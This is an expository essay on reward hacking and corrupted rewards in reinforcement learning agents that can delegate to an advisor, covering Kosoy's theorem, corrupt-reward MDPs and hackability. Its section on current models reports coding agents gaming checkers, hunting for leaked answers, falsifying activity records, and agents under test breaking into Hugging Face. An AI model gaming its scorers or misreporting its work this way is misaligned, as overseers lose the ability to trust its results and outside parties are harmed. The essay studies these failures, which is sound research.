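# Reward hacking in learning agents that defer to an advisor, and what guarantees against it require

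## Reward, irreversible mistakes and the option to ask an advisor

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. An agent, which may be a program or a robot controlled by one, takes an action, observes the result, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. One danger is that the agent tries something that causes irreversible damage. Another is that the reward measures the wrong thing. When an agent scores highly on such a reward without achieving its designers' goal, researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

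Several theorists have addressed the danger of irreversible mistakes by adding an advisor, a trusted person or policy to whom the agent can hand a decision when it cannot tell whether an action is safe. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proved that an agent with this option can do nearly as well as possible in the long run, even in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Her proof concerns the reward the agent receives. Whether an advisor also helps when that reward is wrong is a separate problem.

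### States, actions and regret

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can be in one of three states: at its dock on the upstairs landing, in the bedroom, or broken at the foot of the stairs. It can move left, move right or wait. From the dock, moving left takes it into the bedroom, and moving right sends it falling down the stairs, which breaks it. Waiting keeps it where it is. It can return to the dock from the bedroom, but once it is broken, no action has any effect. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the bedroom, where the dirt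 is, and 0 for each step elsewhere.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state ("at the dock go left, in the bedroom wait"), though a policy may also use the whole history or choose at random. To compare policies, we need to turn an endless stream of rewards into a single score. We do this with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, by multiplying each reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ and adding up the results. Kosoy also multiplies this sum by 1−γ, so that a policy's score always lies between 0 and 1. Osband and Van Roy observe in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) that discounting by γ is much like having a horizon of about 1/(1−γ), so an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 plans over roughly a hundred steps.

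Regret is the value an agent loses relative to some standard, most often the best possible policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it as the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best informed policy. In the house, with γ at 0.99, the best policy goes left at once and scores 0.99. A robot that spends ten steps at the dock before going left scores about 0.895, so its regret is about 0.095. With γ at 0.999, the same delay gives a regret of only about 0.01, because ten wasted steps matter little to an agent that plans a thousand steps ahead. A robot that goes right scores 0 with either γ, so its regret is 0.99 in the first case and 0.999 in the second.

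An agent has learned its environment, in the usual formal sense, if its regret becomes negligible relative to the horizon as the horizon grows. For undiscounted rewards summed over T steps, this means that total regret grows more slowly than T, which is called sublinear regret. An agent can hesitate, take wrong turns and run clumsy experiments and still have sublinear regret, but not if it falls into a trap. A trap is a state that permanently destroys long-run value once the agent enters it, such as lying at the foot of the stairs after a fall it can't recover from.

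### Why most guarantees rule out permanent mistakes

A learning agent has to try things, and a new robot has no data about where the stairs are. Osband and Van Roy reduce this difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven and hell" ("Heaven or Hell" in later papers). The agent starts in one state and has two actions. One action leads to a state that pays the maximum reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to a state that pays 0 forever. The agent cannot leave either state. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action leads to which state.

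No algorithm can do well in both worlds. Suppose an algorithm takes the first action with probability p. Over T steps, it loses (1−p)T on average in the world where that action leads to Heaven, and pT in the other. The two losses add up to T, so the loss is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. If the two worlds are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected regret of T/2, even if its designer has built in everything about the problem except which action leads to Heaven. If the robot may also wait at the dock, it can avoid the stairs by staying there for ever, but then it never cleans anything and its regret still grows with every step.

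This old example appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which uses it to argue against the possibility of a single agent that does nearly as well in every environment as an agent designed for that environment. In Kosoy's variant, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it keeps taking action a, but taking action b even once ends its rewards permanently. In a second world, the roles of the two actions are swapped. In both versions, the agent can tell the worlds apart only by trying an action that may ruin it.

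Most theorems in the field therefore exclude the problem by assumption. One common assumption is that the MDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states some policy leads from the first to the second. The house does not meet this condition because no policy leads back up the stairs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a related condition called recoverability: an agent that switches to the optimal policy at any moment must still be able to regain most of the value, and recovering from a mistake must sacrifice less value as time goes on. The other standard approach is to divide time into episodes and reset the world to its starting state after each one, as if the owner carried the robot back to its dock every evening and repaired whatever it had broken.

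A third response is to judge the agent at each step only by whether it does as well as possible from its current state. An agent in Hell then always meets the criterion, since every action there is equally worthless. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* defends a criterion of this kind as fairer, because an agent with no information about the two doors hardly deserves blame for picking the wrong one. That seems right as a judgement of the learner, but the criterion is of little use to someone deciding whether to switch the robot on. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object similarly in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

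Kosoy points out that algorithms that achieve sublinear regret under the forgiving definitions, over sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep trying actions at random. This is harmless in a simulator, but she gives a spacecraft and a surgical operation as examples where it is intolerable, when no simulation captures enough of the real world to train in.

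Engineers have tried to do without the reset by training the agent to rescue itself. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compared several such methods and algorithms built for safe learning on tasks where the experimenters could make a hazard progressively harder to escape. As escape became harder, every one of these methods left the agent trapped, while agents trained by ordinary methods with resets kept learning. Learned recovery worked when the agent could easily reverse its mistakes, but failed once the hazard's pull exceeded the agent's maximum force, because escape was then impossible. This is a single benchmark, and the Heaven or Hell argument doesn't predict that any particular method must fail on any particular task, but the results suggest that the difficulty isn't limited to the theoretical worst case.

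### Asking for help

The agent cannot safely acquire the missing knowledge by trial and error, so it has to come from outside. A designer can write it into the agent beforehand, as an exact list of forbidden actions or as a policy already known to be safe. Kosoy objects that what people know about avoiding disaster is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. She proposes instead that the agent consult a person who has this knowledge.

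*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) traces the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. The version in which the learner decides when to ask goes back to Jeffery Clouse's thesis *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996, cited in later papers as 1997). The survey describes two rules that Clouse tried for his "ask for help" agents. Under the first, the learner asked on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over its training. Under the second, it asked when it was unsure, meaning that its highest and lowest estimates of the long-run reward of the available actions were close together.

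The second rule is unreliable because the closeness of value estimates is a poor proxy for danger. In a maze, a wrong turn usually adds only a step or two, so the true values of the actions are close together, and a learner that understands the maze perfectly will still keep asking. The opposite failure matters more where there are traps, because a learner whose estimates are wrong but far apart will not ask at all. Later designs used other criteria for asking. García and Fernández themselves had the learner call its teacher when the current state was too far from any it had already visited.

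In some schemes, the learner never asks for advice. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, describes one in which a human blocks the agent's actions instead. In its example, the agent moves around a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human stops the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a penalty at least as bad as the pit. The agent is not told that a person intervened. It does not have to judge when it is ignorant, but a person, or a program standing in for one, has to check every step.

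In Kosoy's delegation setup, the agent decides at each step whether to act for itself or take a special action that delegates the choice to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor acts, with the same effect on the world as if the agent had done so, and the agent observes both the advisor's action and the resulting state. (In the version by Plaut and colleagues, who call the advisor a "mentor", the advisor reveals the action and the agent carries it out.) The agent thus learns something about how the world works and something about what the advisor is willing to do. Learning what the advisor is willing to do resolves the Heaven or Hell deadlock. If the advisor never enters a trap, one delegation is enough. The advisor turns left, the robot observes that it is in the bedroom, and it no longer needs to ask which way to turn at the landing.

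The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task for this to work. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) tested agents on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps and cells that dispensed reward. The advisor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent that left its exploring to this advisor outscored both the advisor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. The test was small and simple, and it gave the advisor perfect knowledge of the traps. In practice, one would worry about whether the advisor knows them that well. Plaut and colleagues have since proved a guarantee for worlds with infinitely many states, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves one for an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when pursuing reward looks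 risky.

Even if asking is safe, an agent that always asks can do no better than its advisor. Kosoy illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions that pay different amounts, like a row of slot machines. No action there is a trap, so even an advisor who chooses at random is safe. An agent that always delegates to this advisor earns only the average payout, and its regret does not shrink however far ahead it plans. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the advisor's performance instead of the best policy, so an agent that always asks and copies the advisor has no regret. They therefore also require the share of steps on which the agent asks to fall towards zero, since an agent that always asks saves the advisor no work.

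### When the reward is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reward, 1 for a step in the bedroom and 0 for a step elsewhere, is correct. Suppose instead that the robot's makers want a clean house and give the robot one unit of reward for each gram of dust that a sensor detects entering its bin. The clean house is the intended goal, and the sensor reading is the specified reward. For the first hour, collecting dust also cleans the house. Once the floor is clean, a robot that only cleans earns nothing more, but one that repeatedly tips its bin out on the carpet and vacuums up the same dust earns reward indefinitely.

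Tipping out the bin is reversible, unlike a fall down the stairs, because the robot still works and anyone can sweep up the dust. It also destroys no value as measured by the specified reward, so it is not a trap in the formal sense. Under that reward, tipping out the bin is in fact the better policy, and a robot that cleans without doing so incurs regret. An algorithm with a proof of low regret must come close to the best attainable score. If only bin-tipping attains that score, then wherever the proof applies, the algorithm will end up tipping out its bin or doing something else that earns as much reward.

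In Kosoy's main theorem of 2019, the agent is uncertain how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves, and it weighs a finite list of hypotheses about both. All the hypotheses share one reward function, so the agent has no uncertainty about it. The theorem's criteria for safe actions and for good actions both refer to that function.

The advisor, though, is a person who wants a clean house and would presumably never tip dust on the carpet. An agent that avoids whatever its advisor has not shown to be safe might then never discover the trick, or never judge it safe enough to use. But the theorem also requires the advisor to take the best action, by the specified reward, at least occasionally. Someone who never tips out the bin may fail that condition, and then the proof guarantees nothing about what the agent will do. An agent protected from traps still maximises the reward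 it was given, and it remains an open question whether, and under what assumptions, deferring to an advisor keeps it from exploiting a wrong reward.

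## What counts as reward hacking, and why reward data alone cannot expose it

The sensor works in the vacuum cleaner that tips out its bin, but the makers rewarded the wrong thing. The robot could also earn undeserved reward by jamming the sensor so that it registers dust all day. If the makers replaced the sensor with a nightly rating from the owner, the robot might find a way to put the owner in a generous mood regardless of how clean the carpet is.

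Tipping out the bin exploits a mistake in how the makers wrote the reward function. Jamming the sensor tampers with the reward channel, the hardware and software that compute the reward and carry it to the agent. Influencing the owner manipulates the source of the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns from the answers. The assistant may learn to change the user's preferences, for instance by getting them into the habit of giving high ratings, because a user who is easier to please yields more reward.

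In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering, which is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, from gaming, which leaves that process alone. They also count influence over a user's feedback as tampering. For an agent with an advisor, it makes sense to treat that influence separately, because the advisor is supposed to be the safeguard. An owner who sees the robot jam its sensor can still object, unless the robot has won the owner over.

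Their running example shows several of these faults on one small grid. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its designers want only diamonds in a goal area. By mistake, the initial reward function rewards rocks instead. Two tiles hold the settings that decide whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile. A user on another square will correct the reward function if the agent passes by, but the agent can avoid the user. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both tiles to award points and collects both rocks and diamonds.

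Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify tampering from a standard MDP alone. Judged only by the MDP, the agent in this grid has found the best policy. Whether it has cheated depends on which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function, and on which conditions they expect the agent to respect, such as not walking round the user.

### True reward, observed reward and corruption

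An earlier paper set aside the differences between these faults. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked only whether the reward an agent observes in a state is the reward it ought to receive there. Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, has the usual states, actions and transition rule. It also has a true reward function Ṙ, which gives each state a number between 0 and 1 that reflects what the designers actually care about, and a corruption function C. The corruption function takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

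R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The agent sees only R̂. In an uncorrupted state, C_s leaves every reward as it is. Regret, however, is measured in true reward.

One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In the model, the corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1. Another example is a real agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a small lagoon, hitting the same targets and losing every race. Although no equipment failed, the states in that loop are also corrupt, because the observed reward there is high and the true reward is about zero.

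A corrupt state can therefore result from a badly written reward function, a tampered channel, or a manipulated supervisor, as long as the manipulation shows up in the reward. Everitt and colleagues mention deceived and improperly influenced supervisors among the sources of error, but their basic model has no advisor who chooses actions. In Kosoy's corrupt states, the advisor may be unreliable as well as the reward.

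Since rewards in this model depend only on the state, the state must include whatever makes a reward undeserved. To classify the bin trick correctly, it must record whether the dust entering the bin has been there before. If it records only the robot's position and the weight of the dust, no corruption function can distinguish honest cleaning from cheating. A designer can always fix this by enlarging the state, but must either think of the trick first or record a great deal about the world in case it matters.

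### The no-free-lunch theorem

What can an agent learn about the true reward if it sees only the observed one? Without further assumptions it can learn nothing useful, as Everitt and colleagues proved in their no-free-lunch theorem. They let rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and suppose that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Let M be the class of all such worlds, and let Reg(M, π, s₀, t) be the largest regret that policy π suffers in any of them over t steps from starting state s₀. Then for every π, s₀ and t,

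Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max_π′ Reg(M, π′, s₀, t).

So however cleverly someone designs an agent, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy anyone could write.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s). The mirror world's corruption function, C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1−x), cancels this change, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds and the agent behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards at each step add up to 1 across the pair, so its totals over t steps add up to t.

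Suppose the best policy in the original world earns B and the worst earns W. In the mirror world, the worst policy becomes the best and earns t − W. The agent's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to B + (t − W) − t = B − W, so at least one of them is at least (B − W)/2. Since B − W is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

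Suppose the robot has 100 steps and can spend each one either in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or in the kitchen baking cakes, where it observes 0.8. In one possible world, the shower has broken the sensor, and the true rewards are 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking. In the mirror image of that world, the sensor goes wrong in the kitchen, and the true rewards are 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking.

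| How the robot spends its 100 steps | Regret if the shower reading is corrupt | Regret if the kitchen reading is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| All in the shower | 80 | 0 |
| All in the kitchen | 0 | 80 |
| Half in each | 40 | 40 |

No strategy has a smaller worst-case regret for this pair than 40, and the robot could achieve that with its reward sensor switched off.

The argument resembles the one for Heaven or Hell, except that in Heaven or Hell the agent discovers which world it is in as soon as it acts, even if the discovery comes too late. Here every action leads to the same observations in both worlds, so the agent can never find out, even with more exploration or a second chance.

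Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, nothing connects the observed reward with the true one. Uesato and colleagues point out that the same applies to other kinds of feedback, since a corruption function that overwrites every answer with a constant leaves the learner with no information.

I would expect most people to hope that some modest assumptions would rescue the agent.

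The same paper tests that hope under favorable conditions. The designers have certified some states as safe and know an upper limit on how many of the others are corrupt. The agent can always reach any state and stay there, so there are no traps. High rewards are also plentiful. For example, at least half of the uncertified states have a true reward of ½ or more.

Even so, Everitt and colleagues construct classes of worlds in which two natural kinds of agent have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of uncertified states. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1. One agent maximises observed reward. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises its estimate of the true reward. After exploring every state, this second agent settles in whichever seems best on the evidence, but in some world that fits the same evidence, that state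 is one of the worst. The construction needs only two corrupt states and, for the second agent, a mild condition on its prior. Either agent could leave its state at any time, but nothing it observes gives it a reason to.

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it has no independent check on a state with an inflated reward. The paper also studies feedback about states other than the current one, and agents that choose at random among highly rewarded states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) instead assumes more about the corruption. It shows that if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", an algorithm can detect the corrupt states, and a standard learner can then find the optimal policy. The agent's designers still have to know that the corruption has this form, and by the no-free-lunch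 theorem they can't learn that from the rewards.

### When two rewards rank policies differently

A mismatch between observed and true reward is not always harmful. A sensor that halves every reward gives the wrong value whenever the true reward is nonzero, but its readings still rank all policies correctly, so an agent that maximises them also maximises the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compare reward functions by how they rank policies.

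Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected discounted totals that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of specified and intended rewards is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher specified reward can never reduce the intended reward, though it may leave it unchanged. The definition of hacking covers tampering as a special case. Skalse and colleagues regard the line between tampering and gaming as somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects show up in the state.

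The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the specified reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it forms an unhackable pair with the owner's values. When one selection of rooms scores higher than another on the specified reward, it does so by at least 1, and the kitchen can offset at most 1, so the higher-scoring selection is never worth less to the owner. If the specified reward covers only the attic, the pair is hackable, because that reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much.

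The verdict on the two-room reward changes once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns more specified reward than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten (1 versus 0.9), but the owner prefers the second robot (1.9 versus 1). Without randomising, the robot could give up specified reward only by skipping the attic entirely, and cleaning the kitchen instead would just make up the owner's loss. Randomising lets it give up a small amount of specified reward and still clean the kitchen, which leaves the owner better off.

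Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite MDP. On the set of all stationary policies, including randomised ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the counts. Randomised policies fill out a solid region in the space of possible counts, so from a point inside it, a small change of policy can move the counts in any direction the environment permits. Unless both values increase in exactly the same direction, some small change increases one and decreases the other.

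Restricting the set of policies can break this argument, but only if the restriction removes the solid region. The region remains if we consider only policies that score within some margin of the best specified reward, or only nearly deterministic policies. Restricting to a finite set, such as the deterministic policies of a finite MDP, removes it. Policies are then isolated points, and we can adjust a reward function until two of them tie without reversing the order of any pair. So every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that ranks the policies differently and does not treat them all alike.

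*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement of this result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes between the policies must rank them in one order or its exact reverse, so two such rewards cannot differ harmlessly in how they rank the policies. The correction excludes this degenerate case and does not change the broader conclusions.

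The finite-set result guarantees that a safe substitute for the intended reward exists, but it does not guarantee that the designers have written one. A guarantee may also cover very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This comparison is useful, but the proof does not cover any other policy.

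An agent that takes only actions its advisor has shown to be safe also works with a restricted set of policies, but that restriction alone doesn't rule out reward hacking. If the agent can still mix the remaining actions freely, much the same argument applies to the smaller problem, and the specified and intended rewards must rank the remaining policies in the same way to prevent hacking. The advisor helps only by removing policies that the two rewards rank differently.

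Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on clean dishes and very well on what people want. The possibility of such a policy makes the pair of reward functions hackable, even though no realistic dishwashing robot would find it. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their theorem establishes that almost any imperfect reward misranks some pair of policies, but whether a learning agent finds a misranking that matters is an empirical question.

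### Reward hacking in current models

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, language models that read a task, run commands and edit files. Their specified reward is often for passing an automated test or checker, while the intended reward is for writing a program that does what the task asks.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often such agents took optional shortcuts that the experimenters had planted in machine-learning tasks. The rate across seven agents was 57.1%, ranging from 20.8% for a Kimi model to 76.1% for a Claude Opus model. Two language models judged, yes or no, whether each improvement in score was genuine. A binary notion of corruption suits this case well because the experimenters built the shortcuts and knew in advance what an undeserved score would look like.

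Exploit rates depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0% and 13.9%, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both at zero. The two benchmarks used different tasks and largely different models, so neither result shows how often current models cheat in general.

Whether a checker is faulty is also close to a yes-or-no question. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that hacking rates approached zero on problems whose checker was correct. On nine problems with defects, the baseline rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Calling all nine corrupt would be accurate but would hide most of the variation that matters for predicting the agents' behaviour.

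The corrupt-reward model assumes a definite true reward, so it fits ambiguous tasks less well, because it may be unclear what their true reward is. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three of the commercial coding agents it tested, and far more of it on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones, though there were only nine ambiguous problems. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, separates ambiguous specification gaming from deliberate exploit attempts. Its auditors also left eleven borderline cases out of the count, including one kind in which an agent used an edited copy of a checker to take measurements during development.

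*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models hard problems from three large open-source projects in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model tried to recover an answer, mostly on the hardest problems, even though these attempts could not succeed. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. This is plausible, but these runs don't establish it.

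If we look only for states where the observed reward exceeds the true one, we miss these failed attempts, because the agents searched for such a state and didn't find one. Gui instead grades the attempts at three levels of severity, according to how far the agent strayed from what an engineer could legitimately consult. He counts some ways of obtaining an answer as honest, such as remembering a fix from training or coming across later work during a routine look through a project's history. Two agents might therefore end up with the same information and the same program, yet only one would count as having cheated. The corrupt-reward model could express this difference only if its state recorded how the agent obtained its information, and perhaps what the agent was looking for.

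In the most serious case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Many had mistakenly been given impossible exercises. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check.

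Parts of this fit a binary notion of corruption easily. The scorer would have accepted an answer that an agent obtained illegitimately, so submitting one would have led to a corrupt state, with full observed reward and no true reward. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in small tests. If the scorer had relied on those records, falsifying them would clearly have been tampering with the reward channel.

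The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. It earned the agents no reward when it happened, so if the intended reward covers only the exercise, the actual and intended rewards matched and the state was not corrupt. If the intended reward also counts harm to outsiders, the state was corrupt, because the score left out that harm. Either way, the label omits that the agents were finding out how their score could differ from their actual performance on the task. They were also mistaken about the scorer, and they attacked a real company partly to get around a check that did not exist. METR's account of their motives is tentative, because its investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

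## How a delegating agent avoids traps when its reward is right

Kosoy's 2019 theorem assumes that the reward is correct and covers only traps. Its guarantee holds if the advisor meets two conditions and the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule with a policy for the advisor. The agent starts with N such hypotheses and gives them equal probability.

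### What makes an advisor sane

Kosoy calls an advisor sane if it avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action. She defines this precisely using the best score the agent can still get after a given action. For the robot vacuum cleaner at its dock, with discount factor γ, that score is γ if it goes left to the bedroom, γ² if it waits one step and then goes left, and 0 if it goes right and falls down the stairs. As γ approaches 1, the scores for going left and for waiting approach 1, while the score for going right stays at 0. Waiting is therefore harmless in the long run, but it is never the best action, because γ² is smaller than γ whenever γ is between 0 and 1.

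An advisor is ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- **Safety:** it takes only actions whose score, in the limit as γ approaches 1, is as high as that of any other action.
- **Optimality:** with probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is best for every γ close enough to 1. Such actions are called Blackwell optimal.

An advisor who waits at the dock 98% of the time and goes left 2% of the time is sane for any ε below 0.02, but one who goes right once in a million steps is not sane for any ε, even if they almost always go left.

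The safety condition concerns expected value, so it doesn't require actions to be free of risk. If every action open to a surgeon carries some risk of killing the patient, a sane surgeon may still take the one with the best prospects. The condition excludes any action that makes the long-run prospects worse than they had to be.

### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm adapts posterior sampling, an existing method in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Her version adds a test for when to delegate:

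1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis and adopts a best policy for it. It chooses one made up of actions that the advisor takes with probability above ε under that hypothesis. The optimality condition ensures that such a policy exists.
2. At each step, the agent compares the policy's next action with every hypothesis still on its list. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the advisor never takes it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
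3. The agent observes the new state, and the advisor's action if it delegated, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. It removes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it has removed the hypothesis it drew, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that the advisor might take under all the remaining hypotheses. When there is no such action, it delegates.

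The test in step 2 checks whether the advisor might take an action, rather than checking directly for danger. The advisor is sane under every hypothesis, so any action that passes the test is safe if the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take that action or even visit that state. It can act alone in an unfamiliar room if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might do the same there.

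Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could keep the agent asking the same question indefinitely. But step 4 may also lead the agent to remove the true hypothesis, after which the test no longer protects it from traps. Kosoy shows that the probability of removing the true hypothesis is at most η(N−1), averaged over which hypothesis is true.

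### Two small worlds

In Kosoy's pair of worlds, the ruinous action is b in the first and a in the second. In the starting state, the safety condition requires the advisor to always take a in the first world and b in the second.

Suppose the first world is real but the agent draws the second, and its policy proposes b. The advisor never takes b in the first world, so the agent delegates. The advisor then takes a, which it never does in the second world, and the agent rules that world out. From then on the agent takes a by itself. Its regret is zero because the advisor's action was also the best one. If the agent had drawn the first world, it would still have delegated first, because the advisor never takes a in the second.

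A less decisive advisor takes longer to learn from. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the stairs are to the right of the dock and the bedroom to the left, or the other way round. At the dock, its advisor waits 98% of the time and moves towards the bedroom 2% of the time. Once in the bedroom, the advisor stays there. The robot draws one of the two hypotheses and proposes moving to where the bedroom would be if it were true. The advisor would never make that move under the other hypothesis, so the robot delegates. The advisor usually waits, and the robot learns nothing from this because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. It takes 50 delegations on average for the advisor to move and show the robot which hypothesis is true.

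With γ at 0.999, this delay gives the robot a regret of about 0.047. With γ at 0.9999, which makes the horizon ten times longer, the regret is about 0.005.

### Why delegation becomes rare

The proof depends on the agent learning at least a minimum amount, on average, each time it delegates. Kosoy measures the agent's uncertainty by its entropy, which is ln N when it has N equally likely hypotheses and zero when it is certain. The robot with two hypotheses starts at ln 2. Each delegation has a 2% chance of removing all of that uncertainty, so it removes 0.02 × ln 2 on average. Dividing ln 2 by this amount gives the 50 delegations again.

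The same reasoning works in general. The agent may delegate because the advisor never takes the proposed action under one of the remaining hypotheses. Under the hypothesis the agent drew, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have removed them, so it must learn something on average by watching the advisor. The agent also delegates when no single action is possible for the advisor under all the remaining hypotheses. Any action the advisor takes then rules out at least one of them.

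Kosoy calculates that the average gain per delegation is at least

η · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε−1)),

which is roughly 0.37ηε when ε is small. Since the agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty, the expected number of delegations is at most ln N divided by this amount, even over infinitely many steps.

Removing hypotheses complicates this argument, because the agent's probabilities no longer match what Bayes' rule would give. Kosoy therefore first analyses an imaginary agent that receives a signal naming the true hypothesis whenever it is about to remove that hypothesis. She then bounds how much worse the real agent can do without the signal.

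Besides avoiding traps, the agent has to find the best policy among the safe ones, which it does by learning from the results of its actions. If following the wrong hypothesis loses the agent a noticeable amount of reward during an interval, the rewards in that interval must differ between hypotheses, so they help the agent tell the hypotheses apart. Each such interval reduces the same limited uncertainty.

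Theorem 1 adds up the losses. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the agent's regret is at most

C · [ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N / η) + (1−γ)T ln N · (1/ε + |A|) / η²].

|A| is the number of actions, and C is a constant that Kosoy proves exists but does not calculate. t̄ measures how much reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake, in units of the maximum reward for one step. In the house, t̄ is 1 because a robot that waits needlessly loses one step in the bedroom.

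The term ηN accounts for the chance of removing the true hypothesis. The term t̄/T arises because each interval can leave the agent in an inconvenient state, though not in a trap, and longer intervals mean fewer transitions between them. The square-root term accounts for the intervals spent following wrong hypotheses, and the last term accounts for the disruption from delegating.

The designer chooses η and T, and faces a trade-off. A lower threshold makes it less likely that the agent will remove the truth, but the agent then asks more questions. Kosoy lets η shrink in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grow in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4), which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate. The result is Corollary 1, which holds for every hypothesis on the list and not only on average:

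regret < C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

The number of delegations grows in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold, so the share of steps on which the agent delegates falls to a thousandth of its earlier value. The designer has to choose γ in advance because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

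### The bound in numbers

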